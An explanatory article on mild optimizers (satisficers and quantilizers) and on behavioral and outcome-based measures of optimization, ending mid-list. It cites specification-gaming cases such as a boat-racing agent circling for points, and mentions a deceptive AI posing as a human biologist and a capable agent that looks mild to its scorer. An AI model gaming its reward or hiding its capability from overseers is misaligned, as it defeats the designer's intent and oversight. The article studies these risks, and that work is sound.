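# Scoring satisficers and quantilizers: what behavioral and outcome-based measures of optimization can and cannot show

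## Satisficers, quantilizers and the two ways of scoring them

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an optimizer is a system that chooses among possible actions to advance some goal. The textbook case is the maximizer, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best result on average. A mild optimizer is designed to pursue a goal without pushing for the best attainable result. Two such designs recur in the AI safety literature. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few of the actions that people already regard as normal or safe.

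To check that such an agent is mild, its builders need a measure of how strongly a system optimizes. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds. Behavioral measures test how well a goal explains what the agent does, and outcome-based measures estimate how likely the result was to come about anyway. Both give a successful maximizer the top score, but it is much less clear what they show about an agent that holds back on purpose.

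### Why anyone wants an agent that stops short

A goal that a designer can write down usually leaves something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, announced the work in *New paper*, which reproduces an example from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. In her example, a maximizer has the task of winning money on the stock market. The goal doesn't cover market crashes, so if the most profitable plan happens to cause one, the agent has no reason to prefer another plan.

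The problem gets worse as the agent searches more thoroughly. On ordinary plans, the written goal mostly agrees with the designer's real wishes, because the designer had such plans in mind when writing it. On strange plans the two can differ, and some strange plans score very well precisely because they sacrifice something the goal omits. An agent that considers a handful of familiar options will rarely find one of these plans, but an agent that searches everything for the highest score is likely to choose one. MIRI also gives a medical example, in which a system with the goal of cutting cancer rates does so by giving people some other terminal illness.

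*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several small examples of this failure. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its best score by circling in one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and then fell over. Carey also produced the failure deliberately in three simulated tasks by giving a learning agent a rough stand-in for the real reward. Each time, the agent did well on the stand-in and badly on the real objective. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go on to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. Because Carey chose the mismatched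 rewards, the experiments show how the failure happens, but not how often it would occur elsewhere.

A designer can respond to errors in a goal by writing a better one. Mild optimization is for designers who expect some error to remain however many times they rewrite it, and who would accept a less impressive result for a smaller chance of a bizarre one. MIRI acknowledges that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with some of the risks.

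### Satisficing and quantilizing

Satisficing, the older of the two ideas, comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed an agent who compares all the options and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people do this when choices are complex. He proposed a simpler rule, in which the agent divides possible results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, searches, and takes the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. A chess player who sees a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. There were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, but searching for clearly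 winning positions let him examine fewer than 100. In a companion paper the next year, he used the verb "satisfice" for this behavior.

Simon's agents stop early because they lack the knowledge and computing power to do better. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than sixty years of research, concludes that satisficing typically does worse than optimization when the agent knows all the options and the odds, but can work very well when it does not. The AI safety literature borrowed Simon's rule for a different purpose, to restrain a system that could do better if it tried. The rule does not settle which satisfactory option the agent will take, and Simon remarked that an observer would find this hard to predict without a theory of the order in which people examine their options. This hardly matters for someone selling a house, but the first plan that clears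 a powerful AI system's threshold might be dangerous.

Taylor's quantilizer fills the gap with a random draw. It starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer regards as normal or safe, such as the things people do in the same situation, weighted by how often they do them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q (the best 10 percent for a 0.1-quantilizer), and draws one of them at random. If the base distribution describes human behavior, the result is a compromise between a person and a maximizer, and an action that people almost never take stays fairly unlikely even when it scores extremely well. Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution directly. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the online forum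 LessWrong, treats it as a theoretical tool more than a design that engineers could build today.

### Utility, policies, entropy and divergence

Both kinds of score use a few standard quantities. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome meets a given goal. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a trading agent's utility is its profit in thousands of dollars. Buying a stock with a 50% chance of gaining $7,000 and a 50% chance of losing $3,000 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.

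An agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each available action. Suppose the trading agent has four actions, and human traders choose among them with the invented frequencies below, which form the base distribution. The columns to the right give the policies of four agents facing the same choice.

| Action | Expected utility | Human traders (base) | Maximizer | 0.2-quantilizer | Softmax, β = 0.69 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
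|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cash | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Buy an index fund | 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Buy a single stock | 2 | 19% | 0% | 95% | 26.7% | 2.5% |
| Manipulate the price | 3 | 1% | 100% | 5% | 53.3% | 92.5% |

The maximizer manipulates the price every time, since its goal is profit alone. The 0.2-quantilizer samples from the most profitable 20 percent of human behavior, which consists of 19 percentage points of stock-picking and one of manipulation, so it manipulates the price one time in twenty.

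Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is. It is the average of the negative logarithm of each action's probability, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If it takes one of them 80 percent of the time, the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. A maximizer with a single best action has an entropy of zero.

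KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. A policy's divergence from the base distribution is the base-2 logarithm of the policy's probability for each action divided by the base probability, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the policy takes them. The maximizer in the table always takes an action that human traders take 1 percent of the time, so the ratio is 100 and the divergence is 6.6 bits. The quantilizer is five times as likely as the traders to take each of its two remaining actions, so its divergence is 2.3 bits. Measured in the opposite direction, from the traders to the maximizer, the divergence is infinite because the traders do things that the maximizer never does.

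The last two columns contain standard models of an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly. A softmax policy makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. At β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, each extra unit of expected utility doubles the probability, so the four actions have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches the maximizer. *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) presents the same formula as a model of human choice, because people pick better options more often and make more mistakes when the stakes are low.

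An epsilon-greedy policy picks the best action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the best one. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it picks the best one 92.5 percent of the time. It is as likely to pick the worst action as the second best, whereas a softmax agent's mistakes are mostly actions nearly as good as the best.

### Two ways to measure optimization

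Behavioral measures build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Roughly, an observer assumes that the agent pursues a particular utility function with some level of skill, finds the level that best fits the agent's behavior, and records how much better the resulting predictions are than random guessing. For a single choice, the skill level is the β of a softmax policy. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that moves toward it 80 percent of the time scores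 0.19.

Outcome-based measures score an agent by how unlikely so good a result would have been without it, regardless of how it chose. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, ranks outcomes by preference and counts or weighs those at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller their share of all outcomes, the more optimization has occurred. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post, adds a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes puts the agent in the top quarter, which scores 2 bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of one quarter).

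An agent can do a lot and still score low on this scale. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit, because half the tosses would have satisfied the goal anyway.

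Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, ranked by expected utility. Each action's result is certain, and all the actions are equally likely under both the base distribution and the default distribution. A maximizer takes the top action. A result at least that good has a default probability of one in a thousand, so the maximizer scores 10.0 bits. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions, and a typical draw, the 50th best, scores 4.3 bits. The quantilizer's behavioral score is also lower than the maximizer's, because an observer who knows its goal still cannot tell which action it will take.

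An agent that wants the best action, but whose estimates are too coarse to distinguish the top 100, will pick one of them at random. It gives each of the 1,000 actions the same probability as the quantilizer does, so both scores are the same for the two agents. Similarly, a mouse that deliberately wanders off a fifth of the time and a mouse with a poor sense of smell can both score 0.19. Incompetence and confusion lower both scores, just as deliberate randomness does. But the agent with coarse estimates would choose the top action if its estimates improved, and the quantilizer would not. So we can't use either score alone to distinguish an agent that is safely mild from one that is merely weak or confused, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less danger.

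## Writing a mild optimizer down as a policy

To score an agent that nobody has built yet, you need its exact policy. A base distribution, a utility function and a value of q almost completely determine a quantilizer's policy. "Satisficer" is a much looser term that covers a family of policies, some of which are identical to a maximizer's.

### The quantilizer

Suppose the base distribution gives action a the probability P(a). The definition in Carey starts with a cutoff, which is the lowest level of expected utility for which all the better actions have a combined base probability of q or less. If only one action sits exactly at the cutoff, the quantilizer takes action a with probability

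- P(a) / q, if a is above the cutoff;
- 1 − (combined base probability of all actions above the cutoff) / q, if a is at the cutoff;
- 0, if a is below the cutoff.

In the trading example, the two most profitable actions have a combined base probability of exactly 20 percent, so the 0.2-quantilizer had no probability left for a third. A 0.25-quantilizer manipulates the price 4 percent of the time (1 percent / 0.25), buys a single stock 76 percent of the time (19 percent / 0.25), and buys the index fund the remaining 20 percent of the time. Human traders buy the index fund 30 percent of the time.

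No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The factor is exactly 1/q for actions above the cutoff. It is at most 1/q for the action at the cutoff, because the actions at or above the cutoff have a combined base probability of at least q. A policy's peak ratio is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any action, and the quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on this number.

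At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero base probability. A plan with zero base probability keeps zero probability at every q, however well it scores.

Ties need one more rule. Suppose the traders had two equally profitable index funds and bought each 15 percent of the time. Carey allows an arbitrary order among tied actions, so the 0.25-quantilizer might buy one fund 20 percent of the time and never buy the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits that 20 percent in proportion to base probability, so each fund would get 10 percent. The expected profit is the same either way, but the choice of rule matters if the funds differ in some harm that the goal omits.

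The random draw is essential to the design. Carey points out in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that agents meant to be mild optimizers, but built to maximize a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behavior, tend to settle on one fixed action. If the base distribution is uniform, every action resembles it equally well, so such an agent is an ordinary maximizer.

### The thousand-action example

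The example with 1,000 equally likely actions now needs numbers. Let the utilities run from 0.001 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001.

| Agent | Policy | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | Each of the 1,000 actions with probability 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Each of the top 100 actions with probability 0.01 | 0.9505 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.901, uniform choice | Each of the top 100 actions with probability 0.01 | 0.9505 |
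| Maximizer | The top action every time | 1 |

The quantilizer's cutoff is 0.900, and the 100 actions above it have a combined base probability of exactly 0.1. It achieves about 5 percent less than the maximum utility, but it takes the top action only one time in a hundred. The random chooser is a quantilizer with q = 1, and the maximizer is a quantilizer with q = 0.001, the base probability of a single action.

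The satisficer's policy matches the quantilizer's only because the table specifies a uniform choice. A threshold of 0.901 excludes 900 actions but does not determine how the agent chooses among the other 100.

### What "good enough" leaves open

A satisficer's threshold can mean two things, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He considers an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9. If the target applies to expected utility, the agent meets it once it is 90 percent sure of having built ten. If the target applies to utility itself, the agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to it, but it still tries to make the first nine as certain as possible, and Armstrong imagines it obsessively counting the ones it has.

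A commenter on the post proposed a gamble that the two agents judge differently. It offers a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, and nothing otherwise. The expected number is 10, so the agent with a target for expected utility finds the gamble acceptable. The agent with capped utility values it at practically zero and would much rather make nine paperclips. Simon's original rule is stricter than either, since it calls for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

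Another comment compares a guaranteed 20 paperclips with a 90 percent chance of an astronomical number. Both options have an expected value above a target of 9, so Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent between them, and a reply concedes that it would need a tie-breaker. Armstrong returned to the problem in 2015 and described satisficers' behavior as undefined. His 2011 post is better known for its argument that a satisficer able to modify itself could meet its target by becoming a maximizer.

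The simplest tie-breaker is to choose uniformly at random among all options that meet the threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines a satisficer this way. This rule is easy to calculate with, but the agent must know every acceptable option before choosing one.

Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option found avoids that requirement, and the policy then depends on the order of search. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) makes this precise by giving the agent a utility function, a threshold and a probability for each possible search order. In one of its examples, options a and b are good enough and option c is not. The search orders in which a comes before b have a combined probability of 3/8, so the agent picks a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8. If nothing clears the threshold, the agent takes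 the best option it saw, so a satisficer with an unreachable threshold is a maximizer.

A designer could also tell the agent to choose the acceptable option that takes the least effort or has the smallest side effects. This is probably closest to what most people picture when they hear "satisficer", an agent that does the minimum necessary. But this agent is also an optimizer, since it minimizes effort or side effects among the acceptable options. If the designer's measure of effort or side effects leaves something out, the agent has the same reason to exploit the omission as a maximizer has to exploit a flawed goal.

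In the thousand-action example, all three rules can use a threshold of 0.901. Choosing uniformly among the actions that meet it gives a mean utility of 0.9505. An agent that examines the actions from best to worst stops at the first one, so its policy is exactly the maximizer's. If better actions cost more, an agent that minimizes cost among the actions that meet the threshold always takes the one worth 0.901.

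Aguiar and colleagues prove that a satisficer can reproduce any pattern of choices if its search order can vary from one set of options to another, so calling an agent a satisficer then rules out nothing about its behavior. One that does this finds every option good enough, so it takes the first one it examines, and it examines each option first as often as the observed agent chose it.

The economists give the satisficing model some testable content by assuming that the agent has some chance of coming across any option first and that no two options are equally good. A satisficer's choices can then vary only among options above its threshold. For example, an agent that always picks a over b, but sometimes picks b and sometimes c when offered only b and c, can't be a satisficer of this kind. Picking both b and c would mean that b is good enough, so the agent would sometimes come across b before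 a and take it. An agent that always has some chance of choosing each available option still passes the test, so every softmax agent passes, however strongly it favors the best option.

A maximizer can also use a threshold. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, the seller should accept an offer that beats what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price the day before. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect $16,250, which is the acceptance price one day earlier. This seller takes the first offer above that day's threshold, just like a satisficer, and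 gets the highest possible expected price.

### Searching until something is good enough

One way of searching turns a satisficer into a quantilizer. The agent draws an action at random from the base distribution, accepts it if it clears the threshold, and otherwise draws again. Let p be the base probability that a draw clears the threshold. The agent ends up with a particular acceptable action a if it draws a first, or fails once and then draws a, or fails twice and then draws a, and so on. The probability is

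P(a) + (1 − p) × P(a) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> × P(a) + … = P(a) / p.

Unacceptable actions have probability 0. This is the quantilizer's formula with q = p, and no action at the cutoff is only partly included. The agent makes 1/p draws on average. With a threshold of 0.901 in the thousand-action example, p is 0.1, so the average is ten draws, though about 4 percent of searches take more than 30.

When q falls partway through an action's base probability, the policy can accept that action only some of the time. For example, the 0.25-quantilizer of human trading can draw from what traders do, accept every draw that is a single stock or a price manipulation, and accept an index fund one time in six. It then accepts 25 percent of all draws (20 points from single stocks and manipulations, plus a sixth of the 30 points from index funds), and a fifth of the accepted draws are index funds, as the definition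 requires.

The agent should choose actions by their expected utility, not by the reward they happened to produce. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal by Benjamin Kolb, treats quantilizing as sampling from a reference policy on the condition that the total reward reaches a threshold. Kolb notes that this matches quantilization if the agent fully controls what happens, but can make it seek or avoid risk if chance plays a part. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the threshold is 10, only gambles ever reach it, so an agent that copies the successful cases will always gamble and average 1 instead of 5.

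Drawing a fixed number of actions and keeping the best is a common shortcut, but it gives a different policy from a quantilizer. The alignment researcher Adam Jermyn suggests it in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from AI models. In the thousand-action example, the best of ten draws falls outside the top 100 about 35 percent of the time, and its mean utility is about 0.91, lower than the 0.1-quantilizer's. Its chance of being the very top action is just under 1 percent, almost the same as the quantilizer's.

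### A fixed threshold and a fixed fraction

The two designs behave differently when the options change. A satisficer's threshold stays fixed, so its effective q, the base probability of clearing the threshold, depends on the options available. The table shows what happens to the satisficer with a threshold of 0.901 if every utility in the thousand-action example rises or falls by the same amount.

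| Change in every utility | Acceptable actions | Effective q | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 |
| None | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| −0.09 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| −0.099 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions in every row. The satisficer optimizes less when good results are plentiful and more as they become scarce. In the last row it has the maximizer's policy, although its settings are unchanged. A designer who tested it only in easy conditions would have seen a very mild agent.

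The quantilizer's steadiness leads to worse results when utilities fall. If every utility falls by 0.09, its mean utility drops to 0.8605, while the satisficer still averages 0.9055. The quantilizer also requires more information. A satisficer can test each draw by itself, but a quantilizer needs the cutoff for the top tenth, which must be given or estimated from many samples.

Simon's account of human satisficing lies between the two, because he expected people to raise their thresholds when acceptable options are easy to find and lower them when the search is hard. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, a retrospective on the 1955 paper, describe a house seller who lowers the acceptable price after a run of poor bids. Such adjustments reduce the swings in the effective q, and a threshold that always sat at the 90th percentile of the base distribution would make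 the seller a 0.1-quantilizer. Not every moving threshold steadies q. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, let the threshold depend on the available options in any way, and their model allows even some choice patterns that standard models of random preferences exclude.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer is defined relative to a base distribution, and a uniform one is the easiest to write down. The probabilities are exact, and calculations like those above take a line or two. Kolb suggests uniform policies as a starting point for simple tasks. But a uniform distribution carries no information about which actions are safe, and it depends on how the designer lists them. Suppose the designer splits the worst of the 1,000 actions into 1,000 trivial variants, changing only the list. It now has 1,999 entries, so the top tenth reaches down to the 200th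 best action and the quantilizer's mean utility falls to about 0.90.

Human demonstrations carry more information, because people's behavior may convey what the written goal leaves out. Carey reasons that a teacher may forget to mention some failure in the goal, but should not also commit that failure often while demonstrating the task.

Nobody has the distribution itself, only samples from it. For the experiments described earlier, Carey had 901 recorded runs of the car task, 3,835 of the hopping robot and 380 games of pinball, so the top tenth of the pinball games is 38 games. A neural network learned to copy the best runs, so the agent only approximated the quantilizer in the definition. Small samples also miss rare behavior. Something that players do once in 10,000 games has less than a 4 percent chance of appearing in a set of 380. If it doesn't appear, a quantilizer that draws directly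 from those games will never do it, which could exclude a disaster or an unusually good idea.

A generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing, can supply as many samples as the agent needs. Jermyn considers this the natural way to build a quantilizer, since we don't know how to write down a distribution we would trust. One could prompt the model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and use its continuations as the base distribution. Kolb also proposes using language models that have had no reinforcement learning.

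Jermyn has several worries about this. A single sample may come from someone who wrongly believes they are good, which fits the prompt equally well. Even a good sample is only as capable as an ordinary good person, so it is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person helps with this, but it also raises the odds of getting, say, a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier.

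Smaller values of q make this worse, because the agent favors outputs that are rarer in the model's distribution. Jermyn's examples progress from a biologist who could plausibly be alive today, to one more capable than any likely to exist, to a deceptive AI that pretends to be a human biologist. The formal limit of 1/q holds in all of these cases, but it limits the agent only relative to the model's distribution, which may contain things that no human would do.

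Jermyn also doubts that the method justifies the compute it uses. Choosing from the top fraction q adds log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits of optimization and takes about 1/q samples. Ten samples give 3.3 bits, and 20 bits would take about a million. He expects developers would do better by training larger models for longer.

One reply to the post argues that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behavior, not to make a generative model safer than it already is. The commenter worries more that the training data are unsafe, and suggests reducing the computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs. That could work if the filtered outputs are good, since the second model would need only one sample per decision.

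Another commenter suggests feeding the model's own outputs back into its training, so that its idea of normal performance gradually improves. Jermyn doubts this is safe, since there may be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model. The thousand-action example shows how quickly the agent can move away from its original base distribution. If q stayed at 0.1 and each round's base distribution were the previous round's quantilizer, the agent would draw from the top 100 actions in the first round, draw from the top 10 in the second, and take the best action every time in the third.

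## Scoring by how improbable the outcome is

We now have exact policies for the agents in the thousand-action example, but to score them by their outcomes we also need a goal and a default distribution. Most outcome-based measures start from the measure Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Outcomes can be counted equally or weighted by default probability. Finding the share requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their utilities.

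A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. In *Optimization*, a slightly earlier post, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. Almost no arrangement of its atoms would be a car, and rearranging the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always make it worse. The Corolla is therefore highly optimized, although faster and safer cars are possible. Likewise, an agent can stop far short of the best result and still score very high.

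In the thousand-action example, the kth best action scores log<sub>2</sub>(1000/k) bits. The best action scores 9.97, the 100th scores 3.32, the 500th scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An agent that chooses at random gets the average score of the actions it might take.

| Agent | Mean utility | Average outcome score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.5005 | 1.44 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.9505 | 4.72 |
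| Satisficer, threshold 0.901, uniform choice | 0.9505 | 4.72 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 9.97 |

The quantilizer gives up about 5 percent of the maximizer's utility but more than half of its bits. Armstrong criticized this kind of mismatch in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The score reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, and he saw no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. One commenter replied that the mismatch comes from the optimization problem, not the measure. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99 percent of the maximum utility, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits add almost nothing. Those last bits still matter to a designer who worries about flawed goals, because the strange plans that exploit the goal may be among those with the highest utility.

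A single run is weak evidence of optimization. The random chooser averages 1.44 bits, but one time in ten it picks one of the top 100 actions and scores at least 3.32, which is also the quantilizer's minimum. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, since it uses the probability of doing at least this well and doesn't depend on what an optimizer would have been likely to do. If every plausible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. In the running example, the 50th best action scores 4.3 bits, which a random chooser rarely reaches but a maximizer would always exceed.

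We also need to know the goal beforehand, because any of the 1,000 actions would score 9.97 bits for an agent that preferred it to all the others. Yudkowsky guards against this by crediting a system with a goal only if describing the goal, and how powerfully the system pursues it, makes the description of its later behavior shorter overall.

### Why a quantilizer's score depends only on q

A quantilizer's average score follows from its definition if there are many finely ranked actions and the default distribution is the same as the base distribution. Let s be the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. An action drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so s is uniform between 0 and 1. A quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q of that distribution, so its s is uniform between 0 and q.

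We can therefore write s as q × r, where r is uniform between 0 and 1. The score is

−log<sub>2</sub>(s) = log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) − log<sub>2</sub>(r).

The average of −log<sub>2</sub>(r) is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, so the quantilizer averages log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) + 1.44 bits.

For q = 0.1 the rule gives 4.76 bits, slightly above the exact 4.72 for 1,000 actions. It fails when there are only a few actions. In the trading example, with the human traders as the default, the rule gives 3.76 bits for the 0.2-quantilizer, which actually averages 2.54.

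The average score doesn't depend on the utility function, so two quantilizers with the same q get the same average score even if one's utility function rewards sorting a library and the other's rewards crashing a stock market. The first term, log<sub>2</sub>(1/q), is the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution. The remaining 1.44 bits are the average score for choosing at random from the base distribution, with no optimization.

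A satisficer has no such fixed score. The next table repeats the earlier experiment, which shifts every utility by the same amount while keeping the satisficer's threshold at 0.901.

| Change in every utility | Acceptable actions | Satisficer's score | 0.1-quantilizer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 500 | 2.43 | 4.72 |
| None | 100 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| −0.09 | 10 | 7.79 | 4.72 |
| −0.099 | 1 | 9.97 | 4.72 |

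When half the options clear the threshold, the rule gives 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 bits, close to the exact 2.43. The satisficer's score mostly measures how rare good options are.

### Scoring a plan and not its luck

Because an outcome can be good by luck, Yudkowsky also suggests scoring plans. A plan may lead to several outcomes, so this requires a utility function and not just a ranking of outcomes. The scorer calculates the expected utility of the agent's plan, then finds the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high.

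In the trading example, human traders have a 20 percent chance of choosing a plan at least as good as buying a single stock. Buying one therefore scores 2.3 bits as a plan, whether the stock then gains $7,000 or loses $3,000. The plan and outcome scores agree in the thousand-action example because each action there has a certain result.

Plan scores depend on the scorer's own probabilities. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky warns that a smarter agent may have better probabilities, in which case the scorer will underestimate it. For instance, if the agent somehow knows which stocks will rise, its purchases will look like ordinary gambles to someone who doesn't. A very capable agent can therefore look mild until someone notices the main warning sign, which is that it keeps achieving more than the scorer expected of its plans.

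*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies AI systems that influence people only by giving advice, raises the same concern. It requires a measure of power to track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already were. It also requires the adviser's power to be exactly zero when its messages have no effect. Yudkowsky's average doesn't meet a requirement like the second one, since an agent that leaves the default distribution unchanged still gets 1.44 bits.

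### Improbable compared with what?

People judging a solution tend to give no credit for the parts that seem obvious. Yudkowsky points out that this presumes a base level of intelligence, because the judge asks how improbable the solution would be for a person who makes no effort. The same solution would look miraculous if it came from a random noise generator. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 could believe that AI had made no progress, since programs didn't yet match the solutions that humans find obvious.

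Choosing a default distribution builds such a presumption into the score. Suppose human experts, working without AI, choose with equal probability among the best 100 of the 1,000 actions. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the experts' choices as its base distribution then chooses with equal probability among the best 10. The table gives average scores in bits.

| Default distribution | Expert | 0.1-quantilizer over experts | Maximizer |
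|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all 1,000 actions | 4.72 | 7.79 | 9.97 |
| What the experts do | 1.40 | 4.46 | 6.64 |

This quantilizer looks about as mild when measured against the experts as the original one did against random choice, but it scores closer to the maximizer than to the experts when random choice is the default. The agent's behavior is the same in both rows, and switching to the expert default subtracts 3.32 bits from every score.

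A designer who trusts the experts should prefer the second row, because it measures how far the agent departs from behavior that the designer already accepts. The first row also has merit where random behavior is harmless, because distance from random behavior is then a rough measure of the competence that makes a disaster possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies conditions under which random behavior is useless but safe, and danger comes from extraordinary competence at pursuing a flawed goal. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it is unlikely to get a single code change accepted, let alone cause a disaster.

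Whichever default we choose, the score is very sensitive to the probabilities of rare events. If traders manipulate a price one time in a thousand, manipulation scores about 10 bits, and if they do it one time in a billion, about 30. A few hundred records with no manipulation are compatible with either rate. A default probability of zero makes the score infinite.

Counting every outcome once avoids estimating probabilities, but the score then depends on how many outcomes we list. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that we could list endless ways of breaking the laws of physics, and then anything that left the laws intact would get a very high optimization score.

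### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a few bits

One critic of quantilizers uses the quantity log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) to argue that they add nothing new. The critic claims that a perfect optimizer limited to strategies it can write down in n bits does as well at any goal as a quantilizer with q = 2<sup>−n</sup>, give or take a constant number of bits. The argument has to show that each does at least as well as the other, within that constant.

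- The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a base probability of roughly 2<sup>−n</sup> or more. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will therefore choose that strategy or an equally good one.
- The optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A fixed pseudorandom program can list strategies sampled from the base distribution. A list of around 2<sup>n</sup> strategies will almost certainly include one from the top 2<sup>−n</sup>, or a list a few times longer will. Its position in the list takes about n bits to write down, so the optimizer can simply output the instruction to run that strategy.

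The critic concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it.

The constant is a serious weakness for realistic values of q. A 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to only 3.3 bits, and one with q at one in a million to only 20. If describing the pseudorandom program takes 100 bits, the agents being compared have values of q that differ by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

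The argument also assumes a base distribution that favors short descriptions, and human behavior may not fit that assumption. "Manipulate the price" is a short description, but traders do it only 1 percent of the time. With four actions, 2 bits are enough to specify any of them, so an optimizer limited to 2 bits manipulates the price every time. The 0.25-quantilizer, for which log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) is also 2, does so 4 percent of the time. The proof compares how well the two agents achieve their goal, but a quantilizer is meant to limit side effects.

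### What a measure of optimization should satisfy

Shannon's information theory gave a vague idea, information, a precise unit that works in any setting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, tried to do the same for optimization. Their score depends on a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that results from the agent's action, and a utility function. They wanted it to have seven properties:

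- *Continuity.* Small changes in any of the three inputs produce small changes in the score.
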